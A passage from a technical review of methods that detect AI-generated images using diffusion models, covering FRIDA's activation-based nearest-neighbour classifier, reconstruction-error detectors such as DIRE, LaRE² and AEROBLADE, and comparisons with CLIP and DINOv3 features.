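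Knowledge of events can also mislead. Real news photographs often show unlikely things, so a model that judges by plausibility may reject a genuine one. In the first hours after an event, a search may find nothing about it, and what the model learned in training will be out of date. A model can also give a fluent but wrong explanation, such as citing a normal shadow as evidence for its answer. But a person can check each claim in a written explanation, by looking at the shadow or opening the news story, which isn't possible with only a score such as 0.93.

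## Classify an image by the activations it produces in a generator

A denoiser has to learn a lot about how pictures normally look to remove noise from pictures of almost anything, so its activations may differ between photographs and synthetic images. *Who Made This?* (Bonechi, Andreini and Corradini, 2025) tested this idea with FRIDA, which passes a suspect image through Stable Diffusion 1.5 once and compares the resulting activations with those of 1,000 labelled images. The figures below come from the paper's March 2026 revision.

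### From a picture to a vote

FRIDA works as follows:

1. Resize the suspect image to 512 by 512 pixels.
2. Turn it into a latent with Stable Diffusion's encoder.
3. Pass the latent through the U-Net once at timestep 0, the setting for the last denoising step, when hardly any noise is left.
4. Copy the activations from the first layer in the second half of the U-Net that has a grid of 16 by 16 positions.
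5. Average each activation over the 256 positions, which leaves a vector of 1,280 numbers.
6. Measure the distance from this vector to the stored vectors of 1,000 labelled images, half of them photographs and half synthetic images.
7. Find the 45 nearest and give the suspect image the label that most of them have.

Researchers call the second half of the U-Net its decoder, but it is separate from the decoder that turns a finished latent into pixels. Steps 6 and 7 form a k-nearest-neighbours classifier with k = 45, and the labelled images are its support set.

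Bonechi and colleagues use correlation distance, which in its usual form is

d(a, b) = 1 − Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

where ā and b̄ are the averages of the numbers in each vector. The distance is 0 when the two vectors rise and fall together, even if one has larger values throughout, and 1 when they are uncorrelated. Bonechi and colleagues also call their measure "distance correlation", which is the name of a different statistic that responds to non-linear relations too. Anyone rebuilding FRIDA should try both.

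Suppose 29 of the suspect image's 45 nearest neighbours are synthetic and 16 are photographs. FRIDA then labels the image synthetic. The share of synthetic neighbours, 29/45 or 0.64, also works as a score. An editor who wanted fewer false alarms could require 34 synthetic neighbours instead of 23, and this image would then be labelled real. The support set has to be balanced, because if 900 of its 1,000 images were synthetic, most pictures would have mostly synthetic neighbours, whatever their origin.

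FRIDA uses Stable Diffusion only as a reference generator, so the 1,280 numbers describe how Stable Diffusion represents the picture, not how the picture was made. This is true even for images made by Stable Diffusion 1.5, because FRIDA starts from the finished file and runs a single step instead of repeating the generation process. The numbers can help identify a picture's origin only when compared with those from pictures of known origin.

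Averaging also discards location. Each of the 256 positions corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, so a small local edit has little weight in the average.

### Choosing the layer and the classifier

Bonechi and colleagues chose the layer by training a linear probe on each candidate. They used the GenImage benchmark, which covers eight generators, including one GAN, BigGAN. They drew 10,000 synthetic images and 10,000 photographs from each generator's part of the benchmark and kept a fifth for validation. Each probe learned from one generator's images and classified validation images from all eight. The best layer reached 78.5%, averaged over every choice of training generator.

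A second paper from the same group supports this choice with other data. In *Exploring real–synthetic boundaries in diffusion latent space*, Bonechi, Andreini and Corradini (2026) measured about 26 million distances between pairs of objects cut from real and synthetic pictures. The same layer best separated mixed pairs (one real object and one synthetic) from matching ones, but even in that layer the kind of pair explained only 11.5% of the variation in distance. As a possible interpretation, they suggest that the early decoder layers respond to low- and mid-level image statistics because coarse content and spatial detail meet there.

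With the layer fixed, the group compared small neural networks with nearest neighbours. The best network had one hidden layer of 320 units and averaged 79.1% in validation. Nearest neighbours averaged 85.3%. The difference comes almost entirely from generators that the labelled images did not include, as these validation accuracies (in per cent) illustrate:

| Labelled synthetic images | Classifier | Midjourney | SD 1.4 | ADM | Wukong | BigGAN |
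|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | Network | 98.0 | 85.6 | 68.0 | 79.7 | 49.8 |
| Midjourney | Neighbours | 88.0 | 85.8 | 83.8 | 87.6 | 85.1 |
| SD 1.4 | Network | 89.2 | 98.8 | 61.7 | 94.5 | 49.1 |
| SD 1.4 | Neighbours | 88.1 | 90.0 | 83.5 | 65.9 | 88.1 |
| BigGAN | Network | 54.0 | 53.0 | 79.8 | 53.1 | 99.8 |
| BigGAN | Neighbours | 86.9 | 87.3 | 83.4 | 88.6 | 87.3 |

Across all eight generators, the network averages 99.0% on the generator it was trained on and 76.3% on the other seven. Nearest neighbours average 87.5% and 85.0%. The network trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 does well on Wukong, which has the same design, but no better than guessing on BigGAN, so it has evidently learned the traces of one family of generators. A network can give heavy weight to whichever activations distinguish its training generator. Nearest neighbours can't specialise this way because they apply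 one fixed formula to all 1,280 activations.

With a support set from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the nearest-neighbour classifier reaches only 65.9% on Wukong, while the network reaches 94.5%. The classifier does almost as badly on the separate test set, at 67.7%, so the validation images can't be the cause. Bonechi and colleagues don't explain the poor result.

They picked the remaining settings by trying four distance measures, twelve support-set sizes from 4 to 1,000, and every odd value of k from 1 to 45. The best combination used the largest support set and the largest k they tried, so a wider search might have found a better one. Reducing the support set from 1,000 labelled images to 200 lowered accuracy on the test set only from 88.0% to 86.5%.

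Bonechi and colleagues call FRIDA training-free, and it changes no weights, but they used labelled images from all eight generators to choose the layer, distance and k. A test on Midjourney with a support set of only BigGAN images is therefore not quite a test on an unseen generator.

### Results on GenImage and on newer generators

FRIDA's average accuracy on the GenImage test set was 88.0%. Bonechi and colleagues compare FRIDA with three earlier methods that also use a diffusion model. DIRE and LaRE² measure reconstruction error, and LATTE follows the latent through several denoising steps. The figures are percentage accuracies, each averaged over the eight possible sources of labelled synthetic images.

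| Method | Average | Hardest generator | Easiest generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRE | 67.2 | 56.7 | 74.3 |
| LaRE² | 79.1 | 66.4 | 87.3 |
| LATTE | 82.5 | 71.3 | 92.8 |
| FRIDA, 200 images | 86.5 | 85.0 | 87.9 |
| FRIDA, 1,000 images | 88.0 | 87.2 | 90.2 |

LATTE performs slightly better on GLIDE and BigGAN, but FRIDA's performance varies much less across generators. FRIDA also takes less computation per image than DIRE or LATTE because it doesn't need a denoising trajectory.

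FRIDA does far worse on newer generators. Bonechi and colleagues gave it a support set built from all eight GenImage generators and tested it on 500 images from each of six later models, using the same 500 photographs for comparison each time. Its accuracy averaged 73.5%.

| Generator | Accuracy (%) | Implied recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 95.3 | 91–100 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 73.0 | 46–55 |
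| GPT Image 1 | 72.5 | 45–54 |
| Flux 1.0 Dev | 69.4 | 39–48 |
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 68.1 | 36–46 |
| Ideogram 3.0 | 62.7 | 25–35 |

The last column follows from the design of the test. With equal numbers of real and synthetic images, accuracy is the average of the success rates on each. For Qwen-Image the two rates add up to 190.6%, so neither can be below 90.6%. The photographs were the same in every test. If the support set was too, FRIDA also classified at least 90.6% of the photographs correctly in the Ideogram test. The two rates add up to only 125.4% there, so FRIDA detected at most 34.8% of the Ideogram images. It misclassified at most 9.4% of the photographs, so unfamiliar photographs did not cause the fall in accuracy.

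The high score on Qwen-Image may be due to differences in how the image files were processed rather than to the generator. The Qwen-Image images came from a dataset of Qwen's own, while the other five sets came from the OpenFake collection.

Differences in file processing may also have affected the 88.0% result. Bonechi and colleagues describe no correction for the differences in format and compression between GenImage's real and synthetic files. A classifier that relied on those differences would work about equally well whichever generator supplied its support set, and FRIDA largely does. But so would a classifier that detected a trace shared by the generators. Accuracy also stayed stable when Bonechi and colleagues compressed the test images, down to a JPEG quality of 30, which is evidence against compression as the main cue. If FRIDA had relied on compression marks to identify photographs,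 it should have classified compressed synthetic images as real. The test does not rule out a cue from image size. GenImage's synthetic images range from 128 to 1,024 pixels across depending on the generator, and resizing them to 512 may leave traces.

Noise and blur reduced accuracy more. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added noise. With blur, it dropped sharply at the mildest level and then levelled off, which they attribute to FRIDA switching from texture to structure. That explanation is a guess, but the sharp first drop suggests that FRIDA depends partly on fine detail.

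### Other detectors that read a denoiser

FRIDA takes its vector from the middle of the U-Net. *Time Step Generating* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the final output instead. Zeng and colleagues pass a picture once, at timestep 0, through a diffusion model that works directly on pixels and takes no prompt. The model outputs a noise estimate with the same width and height as the picture, and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, learns to tell from this estimate whether the picture is real or synthetic. In theory, the noise estimate indicates how the model would change the picture to make it more probable. Zeng and colleagues expect this change to differ between real and synthetic pictures, and they add no noise to the picture because it would disturb the details that distinguish the two.

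A separate activation classifier was trained on images from each of five generators in the GenImage dataset, then tested on all five. Average accuracy was 94.1% on the four diffusion models and 95.6% on BigGAN, compared with 78.8% and 72.4% for LaRE². At timestep 50, the averages fell to 87.5% and 90.8%. Processing 100 images took 26 seconds, compared with 277 seconds for DIRE, which needs 20 steps of inversion and 20 of denoising.

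These scores are higher than FRIDA's, but Zeng and colleagues used all of the roughly 330,000 images in each generator's part of GenImage for training and validation. The reference generator was also trained on ImageNet, the source of GenImage's photographs, so the results may not carry over to photographs from elsewhere. In another experiment, a classifier trained on three of the generators scored 100.0% on every group of test images, including those from generators it had not been trained on. A perfect score could come from a shortcut in the data, and Zeng and colleagues checked for one by building new training and test sets from images with a JPEG quality above 96. Accuracy across generators remained high, but they do not describe matching image sizes.

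*Beyond Generation* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to prepare training data for a separate network. According to Bonechi and colleagues, the network learns to detect small differences between photographs and their denoised copies, and the detector then flags images whose features fall outside the normal range for photographs. *Your diffusion model is an implicit synthetic image detector* (2024) also uses a pre-trained diffusion model, together with a sampling technique, instead of frequency traces.

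### Naming the source generator

An investigator may want to know whether a model made an image and, if so, which one. Researchers call identifying the model source attribution. Bonechi and colleagues gave a classifier nine options, the eight GenImage generators and "real", so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

Nearest neighbours did badly this time, reaching only 57.7% accuracy in validation even with 9,000 labelled images. A network with 640 hidden units reached 84.4% on the test set. Its ability to learn the traces of particular generators had made it a poor general detector, but attribution requires that ability. Most of its errors confused Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 1.5, and it sometimes mistook Wukong images for Stable Diffusion ones. When Bonechi and colleagues merged the related models into one class, accuracy rose to 96.7%. In their second paper, linear classifiers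 on cut-out objects also had difficulty separating the two Stable Diffusion versions. Balanced accuracy was 68.9% for identifying version 1.4 alone and 98.5% for identifying the two versions as one class.

To find out which activations the network used, they applied SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output. They ranked the inputs for each class and compared the top ten.

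- The two Stable Diffusion versions share five of their top ten activations, which push the classifier's output in the same way.
- BigGAN shares three with the Stable Diffusion versions, and so do real photographs, but the shared activations have clearly different effects there.
- Wukong shares none with the Stable Diffusion versions, although the network sometimes confuses them.

Two sets of ten activations drawn at random from 1,280 would rarely share even one, so the overlaps are not due to chance. For Wukong, Bonechi and colleagues suggest that other activations happen to add up to a similar effect. Another possible explanation is that the models share activations ranked eleventh or lower. SHAP identifies which inputs the classifier relied on, but not what they represent.

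A fixed list of generators is a serious limitation. A nine-way classifier can only label an image from GPT Image 2.5 as real or as the output of one of eight older models. A newsroom would need a "none of these" option and a way to add new generators.

*MAID* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also uses a diffusion model's activations to attribute images. It runs the diffusion process in reverse, from the picture towards noise, and trains a classifier on the recorded activations. It needs neither the prompt nor access to the source generator, and it also works for GAN images. The paper reports accuracy about 15% higher than earlier methods on the DiffusionForensics dataset and 3% higher on the Artifact dataset.

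Generator activations may not be necessary for this task. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) uses only pixels: it cuts an image into patches of 64 by 64 pixels, classifies each patch with a small network and combines the results. The method correctly attributed 98.9% of images on the DRAGON benchmark and 95.0% on OpenFake. It can also group images by their common source when the generators were absent from its training data. These results don't prove that pixels work better than activations, because the benchmarks differ from GenImage, but they set a high standard for a method that has to run Stable Diffusion first.

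### Generator features against general vision features

Bonechi and colleagues argue that diffusion features are inherently better than general vision features at separating real from synthetic images. As evidence, they report that replacing Stable Diffusion with CLIP or DINO, while keeping the nearest-neighbour method, lowered accuracy from 88.0% to about 61% in both cases. This result conflicts with those that other researchers have obtained from CLIP and its successors.

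Several aspects of the experiment favour Stable Diffusion. Bonechi and colleagues searched all its layers for the best one, but took CLIP's and DINO's features only from the last layer. Or and Azencot found that CLIP's middle layers separate real from synthetic images much better than its last layer. Judging by the citation, the DINO model in the comparison is the original from 2021, two generations before DINOv3.

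The classifier probably matters even more. CLIP places pictures of similar things close together, so a dog's nearest neighbours are likely to be other dogs, whether photographed or generated. A linear classifier can instead look for a direction that separates photographs from generated images, whatever they show. In their second paper, Bonechi and colleagues used linear classifiers on features averaged over whole images. Stable Diffusion scored 98.9%, CLIP 97.6% and DINO 94.7%. CLIP's deficit relative to Stable Diffusion fell from about 26 percentage points to 1.3.

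The second comparison also has a weakness, because the researchers tested the classifiers on the same generators they were trained on. When they trained linear classifiers on objects from one generator and tested them on another, Stable Diffusion's features gave 53% to 66%, compared with 77% to 88% with nearest neighbours. They did not run this test on CLIP or DINO. They concede that the results don't establish a general boundary between real and synthetic images, a much more cautious position than the FRIDA paper's.

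The closest match to FRIDA with a modern encoder comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3*. They used the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3, with its weights frozen, and 2,000 labelled images, half of them synthetic and all of those from one generator. DINOv3 produces a vector for each of 196 patches. For each patch, they calculated how well its features separated the labelled images:

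F = (μ_real − μ_synthetic)² / (σ²_real + σ²_synthetic)

Here μ is the mean and σ² the variance of the patch's features in each group. The method averages the vectors of the ten patches with the highest F and trains a linear classifier on the result. The classifier's accuracy on GenImage was 92.6%. A version without training, which assigns an image to the group with the more similar average vector, reached 88.2%.

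FRIDA's corresponding figure is 86.1% when its synthetic examples come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 89.7% when they come from version 1.5. Huang, Li and colleagues name 1.4 in their main text but 1.5 in their appendix. The two methods without training are therefore about equal. DINOv3 with a linear classifier is ahead by three to six points, though it uses twice as many labelled images.

The contrast is larger on newer generators. The DINOv3 classifier averaged 87.5% on ten commercial models and reached 95.9% on Ideogram 3, where FRIDA reached 62.7%. The two tests used different synthetic images and different photographs, but a 33-point gap is hard to explain by the choice of images alone. The DINOv3 classifier also has weak spots, such as Ideogram 2, where it reached only 63.8%.

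| Study | Features | Classifier | Labelled images | Source of real test images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonechi and colleagues, FRIDA | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Neighbours | 1,000 | ImageNet | 88.0% accuracy |
| Bonechi and colleagues, FRIDA | CLIP or DINO | Neighbours | 1,000 | ImageNet | About 61% accuracy |
| Bonechi and colleagues, second paper | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Linear | About 3,400 | COCO and Pascal VOC | 98.9% accuracy, same generators |
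| Bonechi and colleagues, second paper | CLIP | Linear | About 3,400 | COCO and Pascal VOC | 97.6% accuracy, same generators |
| Huang, Li and colleagues | DINOv3 ViT-7B | Linear | 2,000 | ImageNet | 92.6% accuracy |
| Cozzolino and colleagues, 2026 | DINOv3 ViT-7B | Linear | About 324,000 | RAISE | AUC 98.8 |

The last row is the strongest result for general vision features, and the only one in the table with training data corrected for GenImage's file bias. It can't be compared directly with FRIDA's 88.0%, because one is an AUC and the other an accuracy. Its detector also had over 300 times as many labelled images as FRIDA.

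FRIDA may withstand compression better than detectors that use DINOv3. At a JPEG quality of 70, the accuracy of the DINOv3 classifier by Huang, Li and colleagues fell from 87.5% to 69.8%, while FRIDA's accuracy stayed stable down to a quality of 30. However, the DINOv3 detector by Cozzolino and colleagues held up well at a quality of 55. Both groups froze DINOv3, so the first classifier's drop in accuracy may be due to its being built on ten patches and 2,000 images, or to the test images.

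Even among general encoders, the ranking depends on the detection method. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that the PE encoder scores below DINOv3 with a linear classifier, although PE's features separate real and synthetic images more clearly within small neighbourhoods. In *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), which measures how features change when the image is slightly disturbed, DINOv2 and a small DINOv3 model do much worse than CLIP. A result from one classifier therefore can't show that one encoder's features are inherently better.

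A fair comparison would use the same labelled images for every encoder, with file formats, compression and sizes matched between the real and synthetic groups. Researchers would choose the layer, distance measure and number of neighbours separately for each encoder, and try both nearest neighbours and a linear classifier. They should make those choices without using the generators or photographs in the final test. They should report AUC, as well as recall at a fixed false-positive rate such as 1%, both before and after compression.

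Part of ViT-7B's advantage may come from its size, since accuracy on the ten commercial generators rose from 64.6% with the smallest DINOv3 model to 76.7% with ViT-L. The DINOv3 version with about 840 million parameters would be the natural one to compare with Stable Diffusion's U-Net, which is close to it in size.

Bonechi and colleagues also tested their features on local edits, which put whole-image detectors at a disadvantage. They took about 8,800 pictures from MagicBrush, a dataset of edited photographs with a mask for each edited area. They averaged the activations inside and outside the mask separately to get two vectors per picture, and a linear classifier told edited from authentic regions with 97.7% accuracy. However, both kinds of region came from edited pictures, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell an object from its surroundings. The method also needs the mask,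 so an examiner of the White House photograph would have to suspect the tears before using it to test them.

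## Reconstruct an image with a generator and measure the difference

Reconstruction methods produce something easier to inspect than the lists of activations FRIDA compares, which mean nothing to a human examiner. They pass a suspect image through a reference generator and compare its reconstruction with the original. The hypothesis is that a generator reproduces synthetic images more faithfully than photographs.

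### Why synthetic images might reconstruct better

A generator can produce only a small part of all possible images. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images*, write the reconstruction of an image x as

R(x) = P(x) + δ(x)

where P(x) is the closest image to x that the generator can produce, and δ(x) is a disturbance that the process adds. If x came from the same generator, P(x) is x itself, and only the disturbance separates the image from its reconstruction. A photograph usually lies outside the generator's range, so its reconstruction also loses whatever the generator can't reproduce. The argument is weaker for synthetic images from other models. It then works only if the two generators can produce much the same images.

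The simplest measure of reconstruction error is the average difference over the n pixel values:

E = (1/n) · Σ |xᵢ − R(x)ᵢ|

Suppose four neighbouring pixels in a photograph have brightness values of 120, 64, 200 and 90, and the reconstruction has 114, 70, 188 and 92. The differences are 6, 6, 12 and 2, so E is 6.5. Four pixels of a synthetic image with values of 80, 82, 150 and 151 might be 81, 82, 148 and 150 in the reconstruction, and E would be 1. A threshold of 3 would separate the two images. Some methods keep the whole map of differences instead of the average, so that a classifier can also use the pattern of differences.

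### The full diffusion process

*DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known detector of this kind. DIRE uses DDIM inversion to turn the suspect image into noise in 20 steps, denoises it again, and computes the absolute difference between the result and the original at each pixel. A ResNet-50 classifier trained on these difference maps then labels the image real or synthetic. The inversion and denoising both use ADM, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels.

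Later results for DIRE range from chance level to nearly perfect. *FakeInversion* (Cazenavette, Sud and colleagues, 2024) reports an average AUC of 0.493 for the released version of the detector, but warns that this version has a fault that lowers its scores. *Exploiting the Final Component of Generator Architectures for AI-Generated Image Detection* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also used the released version and reports accuracies between 47% and 62% on twelve generators, which may reflect the same fault. Qi, Ye and colleagues retrained DIRE on 40,000 ImageNet photographs and 40,000 ADM images, and its accuracy averaged 99.4%.

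The 99.4% is also questionable, because Qi, Ye and colleagues followed DIRE's original setup, in which the photographs are JPEG files and the synthetic images are PNG files. A diffusion model may not reproduce the marks that JPEG compression leaves, so the map of differences could reveal an image's file format instead of its origin. In the FRIDA comparison, DIRE averaged only 67.2% on GenImage.

### A single step in the latent

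*LaRE²* (2024) argues that DIRE is slow, taking more than two seconds per image on a Tesla V100 graphics processor, and that errors can accumulate over its many steps. A poor reconstruction may therefore result from these errors rather than from the picture being real.

LaRE² works on the latent and runs the denoiser only once. It adds known noise ε to the latent at a chosen timestep, and the denoiser estimates that noise as ε̂. The noising formula then gives the error in the clean latent that this estimate implies:

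ẑ₀ − z₀ = √((1 − aₜ) / aₜ) · (ε − ε̂)

The difference between the true and the estimated noise, multiplied by a fixed factor, thus gives a reconstruction error without turning the latent back into an image. At timestep 500 in Stable Diffusion's schedule, the factor is about 1.6. If the added noise at one position is 0.50 and the estimate is 0.45, the implied latent is off by 0.08. LaRE² takes this shortcut because a synthetic image with a small error over the whole process should also have a small error at each step. It uses the resulting error map to refine image features from CLIP, which a classifier then uses to label the image.

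LaRE² is fast, but it did not generalize well to a new subject. Qi, Ye and colleagues trained it on ImageNet photographs and ADM images. It was 100% accurate when the test also used ImageNet photographs and ADM images, but only 50.0% accurate on photographs and ADM images of bedrooms. Both tests used the same type of generator, so the classifier had evidently learned something about the training pictures that did not carry over to other subjects.

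### The autoencoder alone

Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, leave out the denoiser altogether. They encode the suspect image, decode the latent straight away, and measure the distance between the result and the original:

Δ(x) = d(x, decoder(encoder(x)))

The distance d is LPIPS, which passes both images through a network trained to classify photographs and compares its activations at five layers. LPIPS approximates how different two images look to people. Comparing only the second layer worked best. Later layers, which respond to larger areas of the image, worked less well, so the useful differences are in fine detail.

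AEROBLADE doesn't require training a classifier. An examiner who doesn't know the source generator can run the image through several autoencoders and keep the lowest reconstruction error. Ricker and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 images from each of seven generator versions. The table below gives average precision for four of these versions, using the second layer. Average precision summarises, over all thresholds, what share of the flagged images are synthetic. Guessing would score about 0.5 because the two groups are the same size.

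| Autoencoder | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | Kandinsky 2.1 | Midjourney 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.991 | 0.777 | 0.878 | 0.924 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.722 | 0.996 | 0.879 | 0.997 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.552 | 0.623 | 0.999 | 0.858 |
| Lowest error of the three | 0.978 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.996 |

The method is nearly perfect on these images when it uses the right autoencoder. Taking the lowest of three errors slightly lowers accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.5, because photographs are also scored with whichever autoencoder reconstructs them best. The errors can also help identify an image's source. The matching autoencoder had the lowest error for every Stable Diffusion and Kandinsky image. Midjourney's autoencoder isn't public, but Stable Diffusion 2's had the lowest error for 99.5% of the Midjourney 5.1 images, so the two autoencoders are probably closely related.

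Ricker and colleagues also map the reconstruction error across the image, and they used these maps to find areas of real photographs that a generator had filled in. Few detectors help an examiner this much with local edits. The map is informative only if the editing software pasted the original pixels back around the edit. If it saved the decoder's whole output, the untouched parts of the photograph also went through the autoencoder and should reconstruct well too.

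### Inverted noise as evidence

FakeInversion keeps the noise that DIRE reaches halfway through the process and then discards. Cazenavette and colleagues first use a captioning model to describe the suspect image, because Stable Diffusion needs a prompt. They then run DDIM inversion with that caption and without guidance, denoise the result, and decode both the noise and the reconstruction into pictures. A ResNet-50 receives the original image, the decoded noise and the reconstruction together.

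Cazenavette and colleagues justify this with a probability argument. If inversion were exact, each image would correspond to one noise latent, and that correspondence could be used to calculate the image's probability under Stable Diffusion. They derive an approximation that needs only the image, its imperfect reconstruction and the noise, so a classifier given all three could learn to estimate roughly how typical the image is of Stable Diffusion's output. They assume that images from other diffusion models are typical in similar ways, and it is unknown whether the trained network calculates anything like this estimate.

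Their test was harder than most. For each synthetic image, they used reverse image search to find a real picture with similar content and style from a web page created before 2021. An existing CLIP detector, with its threshold set to catch 80% of SDXL images, wrongly flagged 10.6% of ordinary web pictures but 55.1% of the matched ones.

The researchers trained the same network on these data with different inputs, using Stable Diffusion images as the synthetic examples. Averaged over 15 generators, the AUC was 0.63 from the original pixels alone, 0.64 from the map of differences alone, which is the kind of evidence DIRE uses, and 0.76 from all three images. FakeInversion outperformed competing detectors at the time, but an AUC of 0.76 is far too low for a newsroom to rely on.

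### Where the hypothesis fails

Reconstruction error depends on an image's complexity as much as on its origin. Ricker and colleagues found that an autoencoder loses the most detail in the complex regions of a photograph. A photograph of clear sky or a plain wall has little detail to lose, so its error may be as low as that of a synthetic image, while a synthetic picture of gravel may have a high error.

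That may explain AEROBLADE's poor results in later tests. Huang and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.747 on GenImage, and the scores for individual generators were almost the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. AEROBLADE scored highest on BigGAN (0.935), a GAN with no autoencoder to match, and lowest on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.534), although Ricker and colleagues had reported near-perfect detection of that model. The size of GenImage's synthetic images varies by generator, and small images contain less fine detail, so size may account for part of the reversal.

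On Forensics Small, AEROBLADE's AUC was 0.604. For latent diffusion models, the family it was designed to detect, it was only 0.528. Vesnin, Levshun and Chechulin (2024), in *Detecting AutoEncoder is Enough to Catch LDM Generated Images*, got a similar 0.537 on their own collection. At a threshold that would flag only 0.1% of real photographs, AEROBLADE detected none of the synthetic images. Their real pictures included 15,000 larger than 2,500 by 2,500 pixels, and photographs that large often vary little from one pixel to the next.

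The method also fails when the detector's autoencoder is unlike the generator's. Ricker and colleagues found that Kandinsky's autoencoder separated Stable Diffusion 1.5 images from photographs hardly better than guessing. Even a small mismatch makes detection worse. Vesnin and colleagues report that the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 differ only in the decoder, yet swapping one for the other lowered average precision on Stable Diffusion 2.1 images from 0.996 to 0.777.

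Some generators have no autoencoder, so AEROBLADE has no matching one to use for their images. Liu and colleagues list DALL-E 3 and GLIDE among those that finish by denoising pixels, and GigaGAN among those that go from random numbers to the finished image in one stage. A full diffusion process such as DIRE's is less tied to one decoder, but it becomes less reliable as generators improve. The closer a generator's range comes to real photographs, the less a photograph changes when it is mapped to P(x). Eventually the disturbance δ(x) makes up most of the error for both photographs and generated images, and the two errors become hard to tell apart.

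### Reconstructing more than once

Newer detectors reconstruct an image several times. Ameen and Islam (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Diffusion Snap-Back Reconstruction*, add noise to an image at four strengths, from 0.15 to 0.90, and denoise it each time with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They expected synthetic images to change gradually as the noise increases, and photographs to lose their structure abruptly at high strengths.

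Three measures of similarity at four strengths give twelve numbers per image. Three more numbers describe how similarity changes with strength, including the first strength at which structural similarity falls below 0.80. A linear probe (logistic regression) on these 15 numbers reached an AUC of 0.993 on 4,000 images. Using only three of the numbers gave 0.987, so the rest add little.

This is the easiest possible test of the hypothesis, because the synthetic images also came from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Ameen and Islam tried no other reference generator and acknowledge that the method needs such tests. They tested the effects of compression, blur and noise on only 24 images. The AUC on those images was 0.833 before any alteration and 0.700 after blurring, but with twelve images in each group, one badly ranked image can change the AUC by up to 0.083. On what they call a clean subset, the AUC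 was 0.824, and they don't explain why this is so far below 0.993.

**Difference-in-difference.** Qi, Ye and colleagues reconstruct the image and then reconstruct the reconstruction. They subtract the second error from the first at every pixel:

Δ²(x) = |x − x′| − |x′ − x″|

where x′ is the first reconstruction and x″ the second. Suppose a strong generator changes one pixel of a photograph from 120 to 117 and then to 115. The errors are 3 and 2, which leaves 1. A pixel in a synthetic image might go from 80 to 78 to 76, with errors of 2 and 2, which leaves 0. The first errors, 3 and 2, are hard to distinguish, but after the subtraction only the photograph has anything left. The disturbance cancels only if it is about the same both times.

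The detector has two classifiers, one for the first error and one for Δ², and it labels an image real only if both classifiers do. When trained on 20,000 images, with synthetic examples from Kandinsky 3, it averaged 94.6% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for DIRE. With synthetic examples from SDXL, the averages were 96.4% and 94.8%. The gain in accuracy was 1.6 percentage points in both cases. The 20% to 30% improvement that Qi, Ye and colleagues report is the share of DIRE's errors that the new method removes.

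They also trained on PNG files only, to check whether the detector relied on file format. Accuracy on recent generators fell from 99.8% to 100%, when the photographs were JPEGs, to about 94%. It fell further, to 83% and 75%, when they compressed the test images to a JPEG quality of 75. They conclude that the detector doesn't depend on format, but the drop in accuracy suggests that it partly did, although most of the signal remained. They did not repeat the check for DIRE, so it is unclear whether the 1.6 points would remain.

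**Diffusion noise and faces.** In *Deepfake Detection Generalization with Diffusion Noise*, Qi, Fan and colleagues (2026) examine the noise the denoiser would remove, without reconstructing the image. They pass a picture of a face through ADM once, at timestep 1, without adding noise. Their method is similar to *Time Step Generating*, but it also maps where the estimated noise is strong and uses that map to weight the classifier's features.

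A photograph has never been denoised, so the model's noise estimate includes some of the photo's fine texture and contains visible structure. The estimate for a synthetic face looks more like plain random noise because the face has already been through many denoising steps.

Qi, Fan and colleagues trained a classifier on each of eleven sources of synthetic faces in turn and tested it on all eleven. The sources included face swaps and inpainting, in which a model fills in part of a picture. Accuracy averaged 80.4%, against 68.1% for DIRE. The advantage remains when tests on the training source are excluded, with averages of about 78% and 65%. But when trained on inpainted faces, the new method averaged 66.1%, below DIRE's 72.0%. The researchers also found that noise estimates for images from newer models such as Stable Diffusion 2.1 look more like those for photographs, which may make the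 method less effective because it relies on the difference between them.

### What reconstruction costs

*Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) identifies computing time and dependence on the reference generator as the two main limits of reconstruction methods. Qi, Ye and colleagues timed three of these methods on the same Nvidia A800 processor.

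| Method | What the reference generator runs for each image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| AEROBLADE | One pass through each autoencoder | Not reported |
| LaRE² | One denoising step | 0.75 |
| DIRE | 20 steps of inversion, 20 of denoising | 1.35 |
| Difference-in-difference | 40 steps of inversion, 40 of denoising | 2.46 |
| Snap-back | Almost 100 denoising steps | Not reported |

The times include classification, which takes up most of the total for LaRE², whose generator takes only 0.09 seconds. One such processor would take about nine days to check a million uploads with LaRE² and 28 days with difference-in-difference. The processing time is manageable for a newsroom with one suspect picture but a serious burden for a platform, particularly for a gain of 1.6 points.

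### Training on photographs that have passed through a generator

Reconstruction can also be used only to make training data. According to *FIRE* (2024), DRCT (Chen et al., 2024) reconstructs images with a diffusion model and uses the results as difficult examples for a classifier. The training is contrastive, so the classifier learns to give similar features to images with the same label and dissimilar features to images with different labels. A reconstruction shows almost the same scene as its original, so the classifier has to tell them apart by the generator's traces rather than by subject.

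Vesnin and colleagues simplified this approach by using only the autoencoder. They cut a million 256-by-256-pixel pieces from photographs, passed a copy of each through Stable Diffusion 2.1's encoder and decoder, and trained ordinary image classifiers to tell originals from copies. The training data contained no generated pictures.

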